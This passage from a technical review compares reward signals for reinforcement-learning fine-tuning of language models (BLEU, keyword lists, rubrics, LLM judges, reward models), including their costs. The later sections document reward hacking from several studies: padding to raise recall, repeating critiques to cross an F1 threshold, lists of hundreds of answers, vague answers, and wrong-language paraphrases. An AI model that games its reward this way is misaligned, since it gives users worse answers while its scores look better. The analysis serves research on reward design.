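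The effect of the references is harder to judge because it probably depends on the limit on rollout length. Gemini's long references worked badly for Chang and colleagues, who capped rollouts at 512 tokens. Jiang and colleagues added references from GPT-4o mini that were almost as long, averaging 652 tokens, but they allowed rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens, which may be why the long references did no obvious harm. Neither group varied the limit while keeping the references fixed.

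Another likely reason BLEU lost to the newer reward model is that this model is better than its predecessor. It later led the list on which its predecessor ranked 11th, but no one has tested either model in the other's setup. A better reward model also can't explain why BLEU lost to SFT, RLPR and rubric grading.

The two studies' SFT results mostly agree. In both, SFT beat BLEU on the two Qwen models whenever SFT training made more than one pass over the prompts.

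Replacing BLEU with another overlap metric might not help. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about recordings, using BLEU, METEOR or one of three versions of ROUGE as the reward. Each reward generally produced the best score on its own metric, and BLEU produced the best average across all of them. Because that average is made up of the same overlap metrics, it doesn't show which reward produced the best answers.

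The speech study also tested adding the reference to the group of rollouts. In principle, this lets GRPO reinforce a good answer that the policy never samples. The change raised BLEU on speech translation, which the starting model had already learned, but lowered it on question answering, which was new to the model. The paper's tentative explanation is that training on text the policy didn't generate is less stable when the model has a lot to learn.

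### Using a language model to compare answers with the reference

References may still be useful as a source of rewards despite BLEU's poor results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what a reference adds when an LLM judge does the scoring. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 health prompts, with GPT-4o mini providing the rewards, and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench.

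| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge without a reference | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge with a reference | 31.7% |
| GRPO, LLM-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| GRPO, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| GRPO, LLM-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference raised the HealthBench score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric first raised it by another 4.2. SFT on expert answers did worst, even though similar answers helped the judge. A reference can therefore be useful for grading even when training a model to imitate it works poorly, at least by HealthBench's criteria.

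Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than the judge with a reference. Their table doesn't support this, since the rubric written without a reference beat that judge by only 0.3 points. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour policies trained with rubrics. In the main experiments, which used larger sets of medical and science questions, the rubric method was only slightly better than the judge with a reference.

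The keyword lists in RLVRR are similar to a rubric that a program can check. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, they outperformed GPT-4o mini's grading by about 3 points on each model. This is some evidence that simple string matching can be good enough once an LLM has chosen which strings to look for. But no experiment here compares BLEU with an LLM judge that sees the same reference.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with reward models, LLM judges and SFT on a larger model's answers. It doesn't compare them with a score for similarity to a reference, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

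Newer studies often use judge-based baselines. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score each rollout in its GRPO baseline on open-ended tasks. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a baseline that rewards a rollout only if it wins a comparison with GPT-4o's answer. This baseline uses GPT-4o's answer as a reference but doesn't reward similarity to it, so a very different answer can still earn full reward.

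### What each reward costs

The main argument for BLEU is that it takes little compute, and the scoring itself is certainly fast. Chang and colleagues measured 0.0008 seconds per response with SacreBLEU and 0.0048 with the slower program they used in training. Their 8B reward model took 0.0393 seconds and the 27B model took 0.0732, so SacreBLEU was nearly 50 times as fast as the 8B model.

This makes much less difference to training as a whole. Jiang and colleagues timed complete training steps for the 3B model on eight GPUs:

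| Reward | Seconds per step | Added by the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 121.6 | – |
| BLEU | 122.4 | 0.7% |
| RLVRR | 122.4 | 0.7% |
| Rubric grading | 128.9 | 6.1% |
| RLPR | 129.4 | 6.4% |
| 8B reward model | 131.6 | 8.3% |

Replacing the reward model with BLEU shortens a training step by 9.2 seconds, or 7%. Most of the remaining time presumably goes to generating the rollouts, because the policy produces a 650-token answer one token at a time, while a reward model can process the finished text in a single pass. Over the full run of 10,000 prompts, BLEU would save 12 minutes or about 1.6 hours, depending on whether the reported batch size of 128 counts prompts or rollouts.

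Memory may matter more on a small machine. An 8B reward model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, and Chang and colleagues did each training run on a single GPU.

BLEU also needs references, which are cheap if a language model writes them. One GPT-4o mini reference for each of 10,000 prompts costs about $4 at the prices Jiang and colleagues give. For their pool of 50,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude's references, $92 for o4-mini's, $23 for DeepSeek's and nothing for Gemini's. Their training experiments took 1,357 GPU-hours in total, so even at $1 an hour the computing would have cost several times as much as the references. Neither paper gives a price for human-written references, which would presumably cost far more.

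Selecting hard prompts also takes work that is less visible. To find the 5,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores, Chang and colleagues needed references for all 50,000 and had to generate an answer to each, which is more than the 40,000 rollouts used in the training run itself. Generating answers without updating the model takes less compute than training, but this step could easily use up the 7% that BLEU saves.

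BLEU could save more by avoiding the need for preference data to build a reward model. DeepSeek-AI, for example, used 66,000 preference pairs for its general reward model. But both groups here used reward models that anyone can download, so BLEU saved them no labelling. It would do so only where no suitable reward model exists, perhaps for a specialised field or a less common language, and where good references are easier to get than preferences.

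BLEU can save much more compute when it replaces a large LLM judge. In the checklist study, a 72-billion-parameter model scored two answers to each prompt, 25 times per checklist item. This took 92 hours on eight GPUs, while the training that followed took about 3. With only three scores per item, grading still took 32 hours.

BLEU has only a small cost advantage over RLVRR. RLVRR's extra references, keywords and style checks cost $21.36 for 10,000 prompts, and its training steps take as long as BLEU's. The two Qwen base models scored 7 to 8 points higher with RLVRR than with BLEU.

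## What goes wrong when the policy is optimised harder

BLEU and keyword rewards add less than 1% to the time of a training step, so longer training is practical. But the longer a policy trains on a score, the more chances it has to learn to produce text that scores well without being a better answer. Which shortcuts it learns depends largely on the scoring formula.

### Padding when only coverage counts

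Extra text can raise a rollout's recall but never lowers it. When Jiang and colleagues simplified their keyword reward to the share of the reference's keywords that appear anywhere in the rollout, the policy learned to write very long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible. Its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, no better than without a keyword reward. The style checks, which often include one for length, didn't prevent the padding.

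Suppose the reference's keywords are "flour", "butter" and "sugar", in that order, and a rollout uses each three times in a row. All three keywords are present, so coverage is 1.0. The subsequence score is 3/9, or 0.33, because the rollout's keyword list has nine entries. A rollout that uses each keyword once, in order, scores 1.0 on both measures.

The subsequence score depends only on keywords, so an answer with 500 words of filler around one mention of each, in the right order, would still score 1.0. Padding lowers the score only if it repeats keywords or puts them out of order, which long answers are likely to do. A short answer that mentions sugar first and flour last also scores 0.33. Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to both verbosity and the loss of order, but their experiments don't separate the two. Separating them would require a reward that penalises repeated keywords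 but ignores their order.

With the full reward, response length rose early in training, then fell and levelled off. With the learned reward model, responses stayed long.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a similar problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to compare two responses, write a critique and name the better response. A model can easily reach the right verdict for bad reasons when there are only two options, so they added a reward for critiques that resembled a human's. An LLM extracted the points from both critiques and computed their similarity. When they used recall as the similarity score, the policy produced far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose.

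An earlier test on fixed examples had not revealed this problem. Wang and colleagues had labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and checked which scores agreed with the labels. Recall did at least as well as F1 in all six comparisons and had the best result, agreeing with 46 of the 49 labels. But the critiques all came from policies that had not been trained on recall.

After a switch to F1, which lowers the score for unmatched points, the policy began repeating the same critique when trained for longer. Its responses became extremely long, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

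Repeating a point can earn the policy a reward it would otherwise miss. Wang and colleagues gave the similarity reward only when F1 was above 0.5. Suppose the human made two points, and the policy makes one that matches and one that doesn't. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and the policy gets no similarity reward. If the policy makes the matching point three times and the LLM counts each repetition as a match, precision rises to 3/4 and F1 to 0.6, which earns the reward. Clipping the counts, as BLEU does, would prevent this.

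Wang and colleagues responded by telling the LLM to check for repeated arguments before computing the similarity. They also withheld the similarity reward whenever the verdict was wrong. The seven test scores they list for the 7B model average 63.4% (the paper prints 64.8%). The average was 62.8% when wrong verdicts could also earn the similarity reward, and 61.6% with no similarity reward. So the similarity reward seems to help when it is restricted to correct verdicts, though these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the repetition check.

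### Lists of hundreds of answers

Like recall, a reward that checks whether the output contains the right answer does not penalise extra answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short medical questions and gave it full reward if its final answer contained the reference as a substring. The policy learned to give several answers when the question called for one. An LLM grader told to penalise this marked 25.2% of its answers correct after training, down from 43.2% before.

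They also trained models to give a ranked list of possible answers, with full reward if the correct one appeared anywhere in it. Four of the six starting models ended up writing lists averaging 770 to 830 items. A second reward gave $1/r$ if the first correct answer was in position $r$. Three of the six models still averaged over 700 items, since items after the first correct answer don't affect this reward.

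This was probably only partly exploitation. When a list of that length contained the correct answer, the answer's average position was between fourth and ninth, and the hundreds of items after it neither raised nor lowered the reward. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the models began repeating themselves and became less likely to stop. A small change in the setup could trigger the problem. When they removed the instruction to reason first from the 7B model's prompt, its average list grew from 6 items to 615.

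They tried to fix this by multiplying the reward by

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - 0.3\,(L - 1)\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of items. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average list shrank from 808 items to 1.3. But the share of lists with a correct answer fell from 59.8% to 26.7%, which is below the 38.7% the model managed before training.

The penalty was too steep for a task meant to produce lists. If the first answer is right with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, the average reward is $p_1$ for the first answer alone and $0.7\,(p_1 + p_2)$ for both. Adding the second answer therefore raises the average reward only if $p_2$ is more than 43% of $p_1$, and any list of five or more answers gets no reward. Even a penalty of 0.1 per extra item lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 36.0% in another test.

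List training worked better with a model that had already trained on multiple-choice questions. Under the simpler list reward, it averaged 5 items and got 57.3% right. The paper presents this as evidence that training on an easier format first makes list training more stable. The evidence is thin, because Qwen2.5-7B also kept its lists short without that earlier training, averaging only 6 items with the usual prompt.

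### Vague answers

Precision guards against padding, but it can favour answers that leave out anything uncertain. Suppose a patient asks how to take a tablet, and the reference is equally likely to be "take it with food", "take it before bed", "take it every morning" or "take it twice daily". A policy that picks one of these matches the reference completely a quarter of the time, for an F1 of 1. Otherwise it shares two of the four words, for an F1 of 0.5. Its expected score is

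$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.5 = 0.625.$$

"Take it" alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 against every reference, so it always scores 0.667. ROUGE-L gives the same numbers. The policy therefore scores higher on average by leaving the detail out, unless it can guess correctly more than one time in three. The patient learns nothing from the shorter answer, even though leaving out an uncertain detail might be sensible caution in a person.

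BLEU's brevity penalty blocks this shortcut. When BLEU is computed up to bigrams, "take it" scores 0.368 because it is half the length of the reference, while a full answer scores 0.556 on average. But even a full answer with the wrong detail scores 0.408, more than "take it". A policy therefore earns more by guessing the detail than by leaving it out, however unlikely the guess is to be right, and this could train it to make things up.

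Cosine similarity has a similar problem, because the vector with the highest average cosine to several references points in the direction of their mean. If four reference vectors each have a cosine of 0.8 with the others, choosing one of them gives an expected score of 0.85, but a vector in the mean direction would score 0.92. The embedding model determines whether any text has such a vector, though a generic answer seems the most likely to. The centring that Pappone and colleagues used should help with text that is typical of the whole dataset, but not necessarily with text that is vague about one question.

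Using several references per prompt would help more, provided the program scores each response by its best match instead of its average match. With all four tablet instructions as references, any one of them scores 1.0 and "take it" still scores 0.667.

The clearest case of vagueness in training involved an LLM judge. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues simplified the reward judge's instructions, the policy raised its score by giving vague answers or grouping several possibilities together. Its ranking score under the standard judge was 26.2, compared with 48.7 after training with the full instructions, so better instructions are a remedy in that case. For ROUGE-L, the evidence of vagueness in long-form answers was only a handful of generic samples.

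One summarisation study suggests that training on ROUGE doesn't always make a policy vague. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind PrefBERT, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to summarise several documents at once. They used embeddings of short topic phrases to measure how well each summary covered the topics of its sources. Training on ROUGE raised this score from 0.513 to 0.533 on news articles and from 0.490 to 0.542 on scientific abstracts, whereas vaguer summaries should have lowered it. Summaries may be a favourable case, however, because the policy can read the details in its sources instead of guessing them.

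### Fluent errors

A rollout can also follow the reference closely but get one crucial word wrong, like the museum answer with the wrong hour. Language models make such mistakes even without learning to exploit the reward. Training may fail to remove these mistakes, or may reinforce them because they are phrased like the reference.

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which their 3B models were asked whether Facebook changed its name. The SFT model generated the correct answer, that it became Meta Platforms in 2021. The model trained on BLEU generated the answer that the name had not changed, and that the company had announced a plan for a new brand name in October 2021 but had not yet disclosed it. This conclusion is wrong, but the answer has the right company, month and subject, all of which could match a reference.

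This error can't fairly be blamed on BLEU alone, because the model trained with a learned reward model also gets the question wrong, claiming that the change to Meta never happened. Jiang and colleagues don't show the starting model's answer, so it may have made the same mistake before training. In Chang and colleagues' fact-checking test, a model trained on BLEU was no less accurate than the alternatives.

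Embeddings pose a slightly different problem, because variation in wording and length can outweigh the effect of a factual error. Suppose this variation gives correct rollouts a standard deviation of 0.02 in cosine, and a wrong number lowers the cosine by 0.005. If the variation is roughly normal, a wrong answer will still outscore a right one about 43% of the time. Such errors should average out over many prompts, unless wrong answers also tend to be closer to the reference in style.

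Some indirect evidence suggests that whole-text cosines change little even when quality changes a lot. Jiang and colleagues used a small, older embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to compare responses with references on new prompts. The average cosine was 0.76 for SFT and 0.78 for their keyword reward, although the keyword reward's benchmark average was 4.4 points higher. On training prompts, the average cosine was 0.85 for SFT and 0.84 for the keyword reward. These averages don't isolate factual errors, and a newer embedding model might do better. Anyone planning to train on cosine similarity can test directly whether it detects errors, by changing a number or adding "not" to references and comparing the drop in score with the drop for a harmless paraphrase.

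A second score can detect errors that an overlap score misses. In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained translation models on the sum of an overlap score and COMETKiwi, a neural network that estimates translation quality without a reference. For Finnish, the overlap score was chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words. After 105 training steps, the policy produced two translations of a training sentence about a woman's fear of food waste. The first referred to the loss of food, and the second used a misspelled word for the use of food. Both scored 0.40 on chrF++, but the first scored 0.88 on COMETKiwi and the second 0.48.

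Training on this sum raised both of its component scores and also XCOMET, which wasn't part of the reward. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO, its English–Finnish chrF++ rose from 40.7 to 43.4, its COMETKiwi score from 41.3 to 56.0, and its XCOMET score from 45.9 to 61.3. The XCOMET gain makes pure exploitation less likely, but it isn't a fully independent check because XCOMET and COMETKiwi belong to the same family of metrics. Shen and colleagues also gave a reward of −1 to repetitive or overlong output.

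The extra score can also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues examined SummaC, a factuality check that measures whether a source text supports each sentence of a summary. It sometimes scored human-written summaries lower than a model's because the model had largely copied the first paragraph of its source. A policy trained on such a score could raise its reward by copying.

### When one reward drowns out another

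When a trainer adds scores together, as with BLEU and cosine similarity, the one that varies most between rollouts decides most of the ranking. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each component $r_k$ correlates with the advantage $A$ when the group is large:

$$\operatorname{corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \operatorname{cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma},$$

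where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

If the rewards conflict, the less variable one can be negatively correlated with the advantage. When the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, the less variable one has a correlation of −0.10 with the advantage, so on average training favours rollouts that do worse on it.

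The remedy is to standardise each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

Both components now have the same correlation with the advantage, at 0.71 if they are unrelated and 0.59 in the conflicting case.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, using three models of about 3 billion parameters each. The two rewards were BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation against a reference, and a readability formula. GPT-4o mini compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model.

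| Model and training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, separate standardising | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, separate standardising | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
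| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, separate standardising | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With ordinary GRPO, readability rose and BLEURT fell for every model. Llama's outputs showed the most extreme shortcut, as some weren't translations at all. In one example, Llama paraphrased the English sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. The paraphrase still scored 0.57 on BLEURT, compared with 0.69 for an actual Japanese translation. Its BLEU score would have been close to zero, since it shares no words with a Japanese reference. A crude overlap score can therefore sometimes rule out a failure that a neural similarity score penalises only slightly.

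Standardising the rewards separately prevented the loss in BLEURT, and the judge preferred the results. Qwen's win rate is hard to explain, though, because it won 88.8% of comparisons with its starting model even though neither of its scores moved by more than 0.01. There were no human ratings to show whether the translations had improved that much.

For translation into Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues compared separate standardising with a large penalty for any output not in Chinese. Without the penalty, Llama's share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with ordinary GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with separate standardising. Adding the penalty to ordinary GRPO reduced the share to 1.2% and raised the win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% for separate standardising with the same penalty. Penalising the specific problem therefore worked almost as well as rebalancing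 the rewards, but someone has to notice the problem first.

Giving rewards equal influence isn't always desirable either. A third experiment combined a learned reward model that favoured long answers with a score for matching the reference's length. Standardising the two rewards separately left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues call this the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but it also means the training achieved very little.

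Li and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea. They measured each reward's standard deviation on about 5% of their training data, then gave each reward a fixed weight inversely proportional to it. Fixed weights avoid magnifying small differences in a score that hardly varies within a group. However, they can become outdated as the policy changes, and Ichihara and colleagues found that such statistics differ between kinds of text.

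### Runaway text after ROUGE and after SFT

Reinforcement learning on overlap scores is sometimes at least as stable as the alternative. Li and colleagues counted how often each of their models produced long, repetitive output, for example more than 2,500 tokens when the average reference summary had 263 words or fewer.

| Training | News articles | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37% | 0.04% |
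| SFT | 3.92% | 3.14% |
| GRPO, ROUGE | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| GRPO, topic coverage | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 0.07% | 0.00% |

SFT made runaway text more common, and training on ROUGE made it rarer. In one failure, the SFT model repeated citation markers it had learned from the scientific references until it reached the length limit. This looks like exposure bias, since SFT doesn't train a model to stop once it has begun to repeat itself. Reinforcement learning gives repetitive rollouts a low reward.

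ROUGE may have done little to prevent runaway outputs. Every GRPO run also included a reward for staying near the target length, which falls to 0.37 when a summary is twice that length. The two runs without ROUGE had even fewer runaway outputs. In early trials, before Li and colleagues settled on this length reward, some summaries reached five times the target length. The result shows that training with both ROUGE and a length reward can be stable, at least in a very small model.

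### Over-optimisation

A policy can improve for a while before it begins to exploit its reward. The standard account comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the large model's score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

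$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and further optimisation makes the answers worse.

A similarity score might not behave the same way, because BLEU gives its highest score to the reference itself, while a learned reward model may give its highest score to nonsense. A policy that maximised BLEU on every training prompt would write good answers, provided the references were good. But the policy can't determine the exact reference for a new prompt, so at best it can maximise its expected score over plausible references. As the tablet example shows, the resulting text may not be a good answer. The policy may also start using padding or stock phrases long before it produces anything close to the reference.

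The 2017 summarisation model's ROUGE score rose while its readability collapsed, which shows that overlap scores can fail badly. However, that result covers only the start and end points, not how the two measures changed in between. The critique experiments come closer to showing this change, since the similarity reward rose late in training as the reward for correct verdicts fell. But an LLM computed that similarity, and the policy was writing critiques rather than answering users.

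The translation experiments provide further partial evidence. Ichihara and colleagues trained Sarashina with groups of 2, 4 and 6 rollouts, with larger groups giving the policy more rollouts to learn from. Readability rose from 0.70 before training to 0.77, 0.83 and 0.87 respectively, while BLEURT went from 0.66 to 0.67, 0.65 and 0.64. The total reward kept rising while the translations probably got worse. The initial 0.01 rise in BLEURT is too small to be evidence of a peak, and BLEURT was itself part of the reward.

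The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. Across all of their models, Taveekitworachai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between the final training reward and later performance. This is unsurprising because different runs used different rewards, but it means that a rising reward curve alone is weak evidence of better performance. Jiang and colleagues plot the reward and response length over time for their keyword reward. The style reward levelled off after about 60 steps, while the content reward kept rising slowly. Checking whether the later gains were real would require tracking answer quality on new prompts during training.

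The most favourable results for BLEU and keyword rewards also come from fairly short runs. The number of rollouts is only a rough measure of how hard a policy has been optimised, since the learning rate and the KL penalty matter too, but the differences are large:

| Study | Reward | Approximate number of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | BLEU | 40,000 |
| Jiang and colleagues | BLEU or keywords | 80,000 |
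| PrefBERT study | ROUGE-L, BERTScore or PrefBERT | 118,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, first experiment | Similarity of critiques | 307,000 |
| Li and colleagues, news articles | ROUGE and length | 720,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, main runs | Similarity of critiques | 2.5 million |

Wang and colleagues saw the repeated critiques only after they extended training, so a run of 40,000 or 80,000 rollouts may end before the policy finds a similar exploit.

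The news summarisation run is the best evidence that an overlap reward can keep working through longer training, but its ROUGE scores were not unusually high. The policy's ROUGE-1 rose from 27.2 to 41.4, while SFT on the same references reached 43.2. Li and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. This is a sensible precaution against over-optimisation, but it means the published scores would not show whether the policy got worse later in training.
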